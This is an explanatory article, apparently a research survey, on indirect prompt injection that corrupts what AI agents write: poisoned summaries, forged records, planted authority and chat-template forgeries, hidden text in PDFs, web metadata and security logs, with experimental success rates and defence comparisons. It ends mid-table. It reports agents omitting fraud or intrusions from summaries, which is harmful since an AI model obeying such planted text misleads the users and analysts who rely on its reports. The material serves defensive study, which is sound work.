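# Poisoned Summaries, Fabricated Reports and Backdoored Code: How Injected Text Corrupts an AI Agent's Output

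## What semantic corruption by injected text means

An AI mail assistant uses a language model to read a person's messages and carry out requests about them. Suppose a business owner asks one to summarise the inbox, and one of the messages contains text that a fraudster wrote for the assistant to act on. The assistant may obey that text, find a file of customer records and forward it to an outside address. This is a hijacked action, because summarising the inbox doesn't require forwarding anything. A log of the assistant's actions will show that the file was sent.

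The same assistant can also go wrong while doing only its assigned task. It reads the messages and writes a summary. The fraudster's message is an invoice in the name of a regular supplier, with a new bank account number. The planted text leads the assistant to describe it as the usual monthly invoice, due on Friday, and to leave out the change of account. The owner would have phoned the supplier about the change but doesn't know about it, and pays the invoice. The assistant's log looks the same as on any other morning. Semantic corruption is one name for this kind of damage, in which injected text changes the meaning of what the assistant writes, in the attacker's favour, while every action stays within the rules.

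### Agents, their reading matter and indirect prompt injection

The mail assistant is an agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any function that software will run at the model's request, such as opening a message or editing a file. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. In each round, the model either stops or names a tool and its arguments. The software runs the call and adds the result to the context window, the text the model uses to produce its next words. When the model stops calling tools, it writes a final report from all the text then in the window.

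In the usual design, nothing leaves the agent's context window during a task, so planted text that arrives with the first message is still there when the agent writes its last line. Wen and colleagues used AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with attacks planted in the tool results, to measure this effect. In tasks of four rounds, attacks that entered in the first round reached their goal 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% for the second round and 0% for the fourth. The attackers' goals were actions, and an injection that arrives with the last tool result has no later call to redirect. It can still corrupt the final report, because the agent has yet to write it.

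Much of an agent's context window is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) classify web pages, files, emails, tool results, stored memories and the output of other agents as untrusted. They trust only the developer's standing instructions and the user's own input, with the caveat that an attacker can trick a user into pasting in someone else's text.

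Indirect prompt injection means planting text in content an agent will read so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. In direct prompt injection, as *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines it, the adversarial text is in the input given directly to the model, such as a user's message. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced both the concept and the name of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, credits them with the term. Until then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something users did to a chatbot in their own conversation. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a stranger can do it remotely if an application fetches outside text.

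Several of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations were hijackings. In one, a mock email client read a poisoned message, looked in the user's address book and forwarded the message. But they also saw that an attacker could let the agent continue its task and corrupt the result. They got Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4, to summarize search results wrongly, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and leave *The New York Times* out of a news summary. When they asked about the newspaper, the assistant replied that the paper had lost its credibility, and in one session cited an article that was actually about Twitter removing its verification badge. These demonstrations showed that such corruption was possible, but Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates, and for the Bing tests they kept the planted text in local files rather than on the public web.

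### A definition in symbols

Write the agent's output as

y = A(u, T, X)

where A is the agent, u the task the user sets, T the trusted context (the developer's instructions, for example) and X the untrusted content that the agent reads along the way. The output y is whatever the agent writes for someone to use. That may be an answer on a screen or the text of a file that the user asked it to edit. Let P be the set of tool calls that the agent's rules permit for the task, and let F(u, T, X) be the set of outputs that a careful and honest reader could give for the same task from the same material.

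Semantic corruption occurs if an attacker controls some part M of X, every tool call the agent makes lies in P, and M causes y to fall outside F in the direction the attacker chose. In the inbox case, M is the planted text in the false invoice. The agent only opens and reads messages, which it is permitted to do. Its summary falls outside F because it omits the new account number, which any summary in F would mention, and this omission gets the fraudster paid.

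The words "from the same material" matter because the agent's output should be compared with what a faithful reader would make of the inbox as it stands, including the fraudster's message. Such a reader would report the new number, and would probably add that the message contains odd text addressed to a machine. Wen and colleagues instead define an injection by comparing two runs of the agent, one on clean tool results and one on contaminated ones, and looking for any divergence in the sequence of actions or observations. That works well enough for hijacking but not for written output, partly because the final report belongs to neither sequence, and partly because honest content changes a run too. If the real supplier writes to announce a new account, the summary should differ from the one the owner would have got without that message.

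F is also the weak part of the definition, because nobody can write it down as a list of rules for software to check, as a developer can with P. Summarizing forty messages in five lines means leaving out nearly everything, and two honest people would leave out different things. Whether an account number belongs in the summary depends on how the owner will use it.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

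A deeper difficulty is that X is supposed to influence y. An inbox summary would be useless if the inbox had no influence on it. The definition must therefore exclude only illegitimate influence, and the text alone is often not enough to tell whether an influence is legitimate.

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send the completed report to a certain address. The agent should describe this request if the user wants a summary of the document, but the request is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Who wrote the text also matters, since an email asking for details of a stock-market listing may be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. Chang and colleagues therefore classify an injection only together with the user's task and the system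 that receives it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) show in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that plain statements of fact raise the same problem as requests. For example, an email might request a travel refund and claim that the head of department has approved it. The refund is proper only if the approval happened. A defence that stops the agent from using anything in the email will block genuine refunds as well as fraudulent ones. From this they argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some honest traffic, because an attacker can always assert something that would make the request proper if it were true. This argument assumes that the agent cannot independently check the assertion when it decides, which is true of many agents but presumably not all.

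Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how much a reader can learn from the email alone. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails whose bodies differed in only one clause, which claimed an authorisation in one version and made a neutral remark in the other. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores are low not only because the classifiers are weak, but because whether the user ever granted the authorisation is a fact about the user, and the classifiers saw only the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian were studying whether an agent should act, but the same problem arises when an agent writes a summary. If an assistant writes "approved by the head of department" when it should write that the sender claims approval, it presents a stranger's claim as its own.

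*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful criterion called authority mismatch. Writing a web page gives its author the authority to decide what the page says, but not to redefine the user's task or decide how the user's agent behaves.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three accounting packages, and the agent reads each maker's website. One maker honestly lists its price, features and a known defect. This information changes the recommendation, as it should, and y stays in F. If the maker listed the wrong price by mistake, the recommendation may be wrong, but it isn't corrupted because there is no attacker.

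Suppose a biased maker calls its package the best on the market and leaves out the defect. The maker has the authority to boast on its own page, and a faithful comparison would report the boast as the maker's opinion. If the agent repeats the boast in its own voice, and the maker hoped for exactly that, then the maker has corrupted the output under a literal reading of the definition. Most people would sooner say that the agent had read an advertisement badly, and I doubt that any wording removes this grey zone. The case is clearer when the page contains something fabricated, such as an invented test result or a forged customer record. This is data injection, which is injected text that works because the model accepts it as a fact or a trusted record.

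A maker that hides commands in the page telling visiting agents to choose its package acts entirely outside its authority. This is instruction injection, text that works because the model obeys it. Wang and colleagues tested a version that is unusually hard to fit to the definition. The provider in their test could write only agent-readable content attached to its own product. The content directed the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it with what the agent knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. It changed no product facts and gave the agent no new permissions. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the user. The simulated users chose the provider's product in 86.9% of episodes in one test environment, compared with 9.5% when the content was neutral. In two other environments, the figures were 62.8% against 15.9% and 60.6%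 against 27.0%.

The users were simulated and the product always met their core requirements, so these numbers don't estimate what a real shop could achieve. They are still relevant to what F has to contain, because the user loses an impartial comparison even if every sentence in such a recommendation is true. A faithful output must therefore be fair in what it selects and stresses, as well as accurate.

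### The forms it takes, and what it is not

Semantic corruption takes three main forms. In a poisoned summary, the agent misstates or omits information the attacker wants hidden. In a fabricated report, the agent investigates something, such as a security alert, and bases its conclusion on evidence the attacker planted. In corrupted code, the agent produces a program that works but contains a weakness the attacker can exploit later.

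The symbols help to distinguish all three from related problems such as hallucination, in which y falls outside F although nobody has tampered with X. Greshake and colleagues recall that ChatGPT once included a law professor in a list of scholars accused of sexual harassment, and once claimed that an Australian mayor had been in prison. Both claims were false, and no attacker had asked for either. Someone who sees only the output may be unable to tell such an error from the result of an attack. The test is to remove any planted text and check whether the error disappears.

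Poisoning of training data changes A, the model itself, before anyone uses it. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) groups this with indirect injection, as "virtual" prompt injection at training time, but the two differ greatly in practice. Greshake and colleagues note that prompt injection requires less technical skill than attacks on the model and almost no control over the model. Prompt injection also leaves the model unchanged, so the harm normally ends with the task unless the injected text enters long-term memory. In an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot that Chang and colleagues discuss, a malicious rule gets into the agent's memory and may return in a later session as trusted guidance. In the notation above, the rule has then moved from X to T.

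Much of the security literature considers only hijacked actions, which are tool calls that the attacker wants and the task does not authorise. *AgentVisor* (2026), a proposed defence, assumes the attacker wants an unauthorised tool call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), another proposed defence, excludes, as a separate concern, patches and diagnoses that are wrong even though their side effects were validly authorised.

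The subject has no settled name, perhaps because it has so often been treated as a leftover category. Narisetty and colleagues write of "text-to-text harms" and say that checks on an agent's actions do nothing against them. Chang and colleagues use the category "content-only manipulation", and Greshake and colleagues use "manipulated content". Wang and colleagues call it a "user-decision threat" because they measure what the user ends up agreeing to. "Contamination" is the least reliable label. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses it for injected text that leaks into a legitimate tool call the attacker had not targeted, and reports such cases without counting them as compromises. Wen and colleagues use "memory contamination" for the build-up of tool results in the context window, which makes attacks easier but is not itself a corrupted output.

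## How injected text changes what an agent says

An attacker who wants to corrupt a summary can give the model an order or feed it a false fact. Both methods work because a language model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts the model should obey and which it should only read.

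### One stream of tokens

Older software had a similar weakness. A shop's website might look up a customer by pasting the name a visitor types into a command in the database language SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with an empty slot for the name and send the name separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name.

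In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns developers not to expect a cure for prompt injection equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A model has no separate place for data. It predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, whether they came from the user or from a web page. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate the problem and should design systems to limit the damage.

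Ordinary language has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. SQL has a fixed grammar, so a program can list the characters that end a value and begin a command, but English has no such characters. The same English sentence can be a command in one task and something to report in another. Quotation marks or a phrase like "end of message" can't reliably mark the boundary, because anyone can type them.

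Developers try to mark the boundaries between parts of a model's input with role tags, which are labels inserted by software to show whether each part came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. They then train the model to rank the labels by authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises several companies' documents on this ranking, which give tool results, web pages and uploaded files no authority. But the model learns the ranking through training and can misapply it.

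*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data, and a way to estimate it from a model's answers alone. *ASIDE* (2025) uses the resulting test, which has 9,160 pairs of instructions and data inputs. An unrelated instruction is added to one part of a pair, and a model scores well if it follows that instruction when it appears in the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. The test covers only commands, so a model could get a perfect score and still treat every false statement in the data as true.

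A model that obeys an injected command may have misidentified its source, or may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. To find out which, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only from differences caused by the tags.

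The researchers then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool results. In four open models, the probes still gave the text an average probability of 76 to 88% of being the user's, and never more than 20% of being a tool's. The models identified the speaker mostly by style. The later the developer's instructions appeared in the text, the less the models treated them as the developer's, and adding extra tags didn't fix this. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

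Telling a model that tagged text is untrusted may not help much. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) wrapped outside content in tags and told a small model, qwen2.5:7b, that everything inside was untrusted data. The attack worked in all 30 runs, as it had without the tags. A general rule against obeying web content reduced the attack's success rate to 66.7%. Larger models probably respect such tags more often.

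### Commands, borrowed authority and forged structure

Attackers exploit this missing boundary in five main ways: a plain command, a false claim of authority, forged structure, a false fact or record, and framing that changes which evidence looks important. The fraudulent invoice from the inbox example can illustrate all five.

To inject a plain command, the fraudster adds a sentence asking the assistant to describe the invoice as routine and not to mention the bank account. The model treats the sentence as part of its task and writes the summary as asked.

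Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a similar case from a public competition. A user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack, the user saw an ordinary summary with no hint that a deadline was missing. The omission alone would have been semantic corruption, but the assistant also marked the message as read, which the user hadn't requested.

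The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are weak evidence about omissions alone, because 39 of the 41 scenarios also required a harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could see the conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually can't.

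Most plain injected commands now fail. Ye and colleagues planted one in a web page that an agent had to summarise, and all but one of the models they tested leaked the user's secrets in 0 to 2% of attempts. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, leaked them in 26%. Ye and colleagues think the models resist because they have memorised what known attacks look like, rather than because they have learned who is speaking. They cite earlier work in which human testers who kept adapting their attacks approached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

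An injected command can also falsely claim to come from someone with authority. The fraudster's email might present its request as a note from the owner, or from the company that runs the assistant. The model then gives the request some of the weight it would give a real one, and writes the summary the fraudster wants.

Ye and colleagues isolated this effect with 212 templates, each wrapped around the same command to send a file to an outside server. Templates that stated outright that the text came from the user made up 24% of the set, but all of the top 5% when ranked by how strongly the probes identified the command as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest. The command was always the same, so its content can't explain the difference. These rates are for stealing a file, however,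 and may not hold for slanting a summary.

With forged structure, the attacker imitates the formatting that separates parts of the input. The fraudster might put a fake end-of-document mark halfway through the email and continue below it in the style of a new message from the owner. The model takes the mark as real and treats the text below it as separate from the email. It may then summarise only the text above the mark, following the instructions below it on how to do so. The same attack is also possible through a log file, since attackers can often get their own text written into it.

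*ChatInject* (2025) forges the templates that divide a chat into turns. It compares plain text with forged templates, and a single instruction with a persuasive seven-turn conversation written by GPT-4.1. In the most elaborate version, the tool result contains a fake dialogue, with each turn formatted with the target model's own markers. The model may read this as a record of what it and the user have already agreed.

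An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to the command in the web page, success rose to between 56 and 70% in every model they tested. In a separate experiment with harmful chat requests, absurd forged arguments, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%). Rewriting the forgery without the model's characteristic phrasing reduced success from 61% to 10%. The models apparently treated the text as their own earlier conclusion and didn't recheck it. If that holds for analysis too, an agent investigating a security alert could adopt a planted verdict without weighing the evidence, though Ye and colleagues did not test this.

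An attack usually combines several techniques, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who gathered 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled thousands of them. Their definition of prompt injection requires the model to treat the planted text as an instruction, so it excludes a false statement with no request attached. The public datasets they used are much less useful for studying that kind of attack.

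### False facts and forged records

The fraudster can leave out commands. The email might state that the supplier changed banks last month and that the owner's accounts department has confirmed the new details. The model accepts this as background, and its summary describes the change as confirmed. A comment that misdescribes the code beneath it can mislead an agent that reads source code in the same way.

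A false claim can outlast the task if the agent keeps notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a network administration document stating that staff normally re-enter their passwords at an outside address to stay connected. The document contains no instructions for the agent, but the agent stores the claim as network policy, and an employee who later asks about the connection may get the attacker's address as official advice.

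A more technical version forges the data that shows where a fact came from. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that a tool result mixes text from different sources. When a mail tool returns a message, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the message's identifier, while the sender writes the subject and the body. They call the service's fields trusted data and the sender's fields untrusted data. An agent needs the trusted fields to know who said what.

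Choi and colleagues assume an attacker who can write only ordinary outside content, such as an email, a review or a comment. The attacker can't alter the agent, the developer's instructions or the user's request, and the tools and services work as intended. But the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives its data. Choi and colleagues obtained some formats from open source code or from output the agent displays. For formats that exist only on a company's servers, they had to trick the model into revealing them, which they note may not always work.

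Let I be the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and D_A the attacker's text, with ‖ meaning that one text sits inside another. In instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

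LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The attacker has the same access in both cases. In the second case, the user's instructions are unchanged, so the agent keeps doing what the user asked, but works from a false record.

The forgery depends on delimiters, the characters that separate one field or record from the next. JSON, a common format for tool results, uses quotation marks and braces. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the tool puts a backslash in front of it to show that it belongs to the body. A parser, the program that normally reads such formats, applies this rule exactly. But a language model has learned from examples what records tend to look like, and a quotation mark with a backslash still looks much like a delimiter. The attacker can therefore write a body containing text that looks like a second email from another sender, and the model may treat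 it as a separate email even though a parser would not.

Choi and colleagues tested this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with 157 cases. The questions were about a particular detail, such as the author of a comment, or about something that depended on the whole result, such as the number of events in a calendar. With JSON data, the models returned the attacker's false information in 31.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 43.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) of attacks. With lists of web page elements, they did so in 33.3% (Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to 100% (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini) of attacks.

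Part of the gap between formats arises because web agents don't put backslashes or anything similar into page text, so the attacker could use the real delimiters. When Choi and colleagues replaced these with near misses, success against GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20.0 and 53.3%. In JSON the choice of character hardly mattered, and even dollar signs in place of quotation marks worked 38.8% of the time. It mattered more whether the forgery was complete. Forgeries that formed a whole record succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3% of cases across the six models, compared with 11.8 to 20.0% for loose fields. The models seem to respond more to the overall shape of a record than to any one symbol.

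The method also worked on commercial products. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude named a forged sender when the user asked who had written a message. Claude Code, connected to the workplace chat service Slack, attributed an ordinary member's words to the administrator when it summarised a channel. These demonstrations did not include success rates. Choi and colleagues also used forged records to make web and coding agents click, run commands and merge code as the attacker wished.

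To test defences, they added 108 data injections to the AgentDojo test suite and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2. They compared the results with the suite's 935 existing instruction injections. The instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence and at most 0.7% with any of the defences. The data injections did far better:

| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
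|---|---|---|
| None added | GPT-5.2 with its built-in training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier scans incoming text for attacks | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks actions against the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans first, and separate agents carry out the plan | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Software adds an unpredictable suffix to each real field name | 28.7% |
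| CaMeL without policies | The model that reads outside text can't call tools | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | The system also tracks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules restrict each tool call and its arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | The system also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections, which contain no instructions to detect. AlignmentCheck approved 94 of the 108 data injections. It sent the other 14 to a human but gave the right reason for only one, so the human would usually have looked in the wrong place. Its poor result is understandable because an agent working from a forged record is still doing the user's task.

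Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's rules to cover the final answer to the user as well as tool calls. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. They attribute the normal mode's weak result to a programming error that dropped the labels from some untrusted values. With randomised field names, the agent completed 83.3% of tasks. This defence blocked forgeries that had to pass for a particular field, but it didn't stop an attacker from adding an item to a list. An agent asked for the total of an account's transactions would include a fake transaction whose field names lacked the right suffix.

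The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably overstates how much safer models are from injected commands than from injected data. The commands came from a public test suite that developers had been able to study, while the data injections were new. The success measure also combines tool calls, changes to the simulated environment and final answers, so it doesn't show how often a false sentence was the only damage. The experiment does show that a defence can stop nearly all injected commands and still have almost no effect on forged records.

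Even a complete fix for forged records wouldn't stop ordinary lies. Choi and colleagues distinguish their attack from one in which job applicants hide invented experience in their CVs. In that attack, the model correctly treats the claim as part of the CV but gives it too much weight. A fraudster can likewise write, without using any delimiters, in the body of an email that the accounts department has confirmed the change.

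### Framing the evidence

An attacker may not need a clear falsehood, because a summary depends on which details the model selects as important. A fraudster could call an invoice routine in every paragraph and put the new account number in a footer. The summary would then emphasize the routine payment, because most of the message does.

Repetition is especially useful to an attacker when an agent condenses its context to make room for more work. In an attack that *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* calls salience-driven compaction poisoning, a document makes the same claim several times in different words. In the paper's example, three phrases suggest that returning customers can skip the second step of a login. The agent concludes that this step is optional for them and records that permanently. Three statements from one author are no better evidence than a single statement, but the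 condensed record no longer shows that they came from the same author.

Where text appears in a document may matter too. Lan and colleagues cite research in which models attended most to the beginning and end of a long text and lost information in the middle. An attacker who controls a long document could therefore get a model to overlook an awkward fact by putting it in the middle rather than deleting it. Ye and colleagues raise a related question for future research, whether an enthusiastic product page could make the model itself more enthusiastic and tilt its recommendation.

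The evidence for framing is thinner than for the other routes. The best measurements come from Wang and colleagues, who studied guidance that a provider attached to its own product. But that guidance addressed the agent directly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis.

### Text the reader never sees

All of these attacks are harder to notice when the person who asked for the summary can't see the planted text. Damianakis and Psounis treat hiding the text as part of how an attack is delivered, separate from how it influences the model. An attacker can hide a command, a forged record or a lie in the same way.

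A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page and, often, a layer of text that software can extract for searching or reading aloud. This text need not match what the page shows. An applicant could add a paragraph to a CV's text layer that no recruiter will see on the page, and the same is possible in a scientific paper or a court filing. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a tool for finding hidden prompts in PDF and web documents, warns that text can be hidden in too many ways for a detector to rely on knowing the particular trick. The page-reading tools that Choi and colleagues examined in web agents remove part of the problem by stripping out invisible content, but they keep visible text such as customer reviews.

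Web pages also carry metadata, including a title and a short description meant for search engines and social networks. Many chat systems automatically fetch this metadata to build a preview whenever someone mentions a link. Lan and colleagues point out that a stranger's text can enter the agent's context this way without the user requesting or seeing it.

One experiment compared four places to hide a command in a web page by asking an agent to summarise a page that told it to leak a secret. With the simplest form of the attack, the agent obeyed in all 30 runs when the command was in the page's title, its body or the text of a link, and in 96.7% when it was in the description. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs with harmless pages. The setup favoured the attacker, with one small model, the secret in plain view and few standing instructions. The comparison between hiding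 places is more informative than the rates because it suggests that a page's description may influence a model about as much as the article itself. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked harmless.

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, reports a small experiment in which hidden text changed the answer itself. Howard used an algebra quiz with five printed questions and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same on the page, but its text layer also contained a request that any AI solver identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, an instruction borrowed from the film *The Shining*, a change in the order of two questions, and an ordinary quadratic equation as a sixth problem. The assistants Claude and Codex each received both versions in fresh sessions, with the same neutral request for a complete answer sheet.

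Both assistants answered only the printed questions in the first version, but in the second they also correctly solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but then solved the problem.

The experiment produced four answer sheets, one from each assistant for each version, and Howard says that it can't support a failure rate. It is also a mild case, because no attacker gained anything, both assistants disclosed the addition, and a complete answer sheet should arguably cover everything in the file. Still, the only hidden addition that changed the assistants' work looked like any other problem on the quiz. They ignored the signature request and the film reference, gave no visible reply to the question about their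 identity, and kept the printed order of the questions.

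## Poisoned summaries

Planted text can bias which details a model includes in a summary and how certain the summary sounds, even when every sentence in it is true.

Suppose a company's log for one night records 300 failed log-ins from an unfamiliar address, one successful log-in from the same address, and then a download of the customer list. A faithful summary would lead with the download. A poisoned summary could mislead without saying anything false. It could say that someone made about 300 attempts to log in and nearly all of them failed, report the attempts but omit the download, or say that a user downloaded a file, possibly in the course of routine work. A fact-checker who checked each sentence would pass all three versions. Yet each falls outside F, the set of outputs an honest reader could give, and each could lead the person on duty to do nothing.

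Omissions are especially hard to notice because they leave the reader no statement to check against the source. To find a missing fact, the reader has to read the whole log, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Attacks written into security logs

Companies have begun using language models to help analysts monitor their systems for intrusions. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a model on three of the analysts' tasks: labelling a log entry as benign, suspicious or malicious; summarising it; and recommending a response.

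Attackers can write text into security logs. When someone sends a request to a website, the server records the address they requested and the browser name sent with the request. When someone fails to log in, it records the username they typed. An intruder can put text meant for the model that reads the logs into any of these fields, in the same request that carries the attack, and the company will store it as evidence. The attacker in the study has no password and no access to the internal network, and knows only that some model will read the logs. The model can't call any tools, so the attacker can corrupt only its written output.

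Pandey and Bhujang compared four classes of planted text: direct overrides, false authority, forged structure and fake encodings. A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions, and a fake encoding disguises an instruction as encoded or machine-generated data. The forged structure included a mark that ends the log entry and a verdict that seems to come from an analyst.

For each task, the researchers generated 200 log entries in the style of two public datasets. Of these, 120 were malicious and covered common attacks, including attempts to inject database commands and to log in with stolen passwords. The researchers added planted text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry and left the harmless entries alone. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini read the entries under four set-ups. The first had no defence. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents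 were untrusted data. The third kept the tags and added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The fourth kept the tags and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels. There were 48 conditions in total, covering four attacks, four set-ups and three tasks.

On the labelling task, an attack succeeded if the model labelled a malicious entry benign. With no defence, false authority succeeded on 82 of 120 malicious entries (68%). Forged structure succeeded on 16 to 22% across the four set-ups. Direct overrides and fake encodings never succeeded.

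Tags reduced the success rate of false authority to 15%, but it was 22% with the filter and 33% with fixed labels. The margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the filter may have made no real difference, but the rise to 33% is harder to attribute to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model forced to choose from a few labels accepts the false claim more often, though they didn't test this explanation.

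Summaries did much worse. An attack counted as a success if the summary accepted the planted instruction, omitted the intrusion, or described the activity as harmless when the log entry contradicted that.

| Set-up | Direct override | False authority | Forged structure | Fake encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7% | 49% | 96% | 0% |
| Tags | 5% | 44% | 75% | 0% |
| Tags and filter | 15% | 35% | 27% | 0% |
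| Tags and fixed output | 0% | 24% | 38% | 0% |

With no defence, the same forged structure fooled the model 17% of the time on labels and 96% of the time on summaries. Pandey and Bhujang attribute the gap to the wider range of choices in a summary, where the model decides what is salient, what to omit and how to phrase uncertainty. Even with the fixed output, the model still had to choose between a reassuring template and an alarming one after reading the forgery.

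The 96% figure is about 115 of the 120 malicious entries. Pandey and Bhujang found that none of these summaries gave an explicit "benign" label. The summaries instead left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act, so a monitoring program that looked only for that label would have passed all 115.

That zero is hard to interpret because it isn't clear what Pandey and Bhujang counted in the summaries. They define the label count only for the labelling task. The one successful output they print for this attack is a summary of an entry containing an unmistakable database attack. The output includes the statement that the entry "has been classified as benign", which a plain search for "benign" would have caught. The result does support the narrower point that a check for a formal verdict can miss corruption in the summary's prose.

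The study also doesn't report how often the model overlooked an attack when the entry contained no planted text. Without that baseline, the 96% might include attacks that a weak model would have missed anyway. The fake encodings serve as a rough control, because they also added text to the same kind of entry but succeeded 0% of the time in all twelve conditions. So gpt-4o-mini could evidently recognise and report these attacks.

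When the model was recommending a response, an attack succeeded if the model advised doing nothing about a real intrusion or not escalating it. With no defence, attacks using false authority succeeded in 34% of cases and those using forged structure in 39%. Fixed output reduced these rates to 20% and 10%.

Averaged over all tasks and attacks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed output. These averages understate the risk in every set-up because half of the attacks hardly ever worked. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average was about 50% with no defence and 24% with fixed output. Against summaries, an attacker who picked the better of these two would have succeeded 96% of the time with no defence, 75% with tags, 35% with the filter and 38% with fixed output.

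These results come from synthetic logs and one small model, which OpenAI released in 2024. Real logs contain cut-off fields and formatting quirks that could help or hinder an attack. The model also read one entry at a time, but a working assistant would usually summarise a batch, and the other entries might reveal the intrusion.

The rates Pandey and Bhujang report may not hold for newer models. Their simulated analyst, whose behaviour was based on earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time on the undefended labelling task, but the real rate was 0%. Developers had presumably trained this weakness away, and may since have done the same for some of the forgeries in the study. However, the forged records that Choi and colleagues tested still misled GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

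### Earlier experiments on web pages

Web pages give an attacker more places to hide text than log entries do. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, built 282 pages, such as product listings, news articles and privacy policies. Half were clean, and the other half were copies with an instruction hidden by one of eight methods. These included putting it in a comment in the page's code, in the description meant for search engines, or in fully transparent text. Two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT, wrote a one-paragraph summary of each page from its full code and visible text.

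Verma and Yadav read the summaries and judged that the hidden instruction had influenced 41 of 140 for Llama 4 Scout (29.3%) and 22 of 140 for Gemma (15.7%). Hiding the instruction in the page description worked most often against Llama 4 Scout, with 17 successes, while transparent text worked most often against Gemma, with 9.

They also used two automatic measures to compare each summary of an altered page with the summary of its clean version. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and SBERT similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. Identical texts score 1 on both.

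| | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries influenced | 29.3% | 15.7% |
| Average ROUGE-L | 0.301 | 0.327 |
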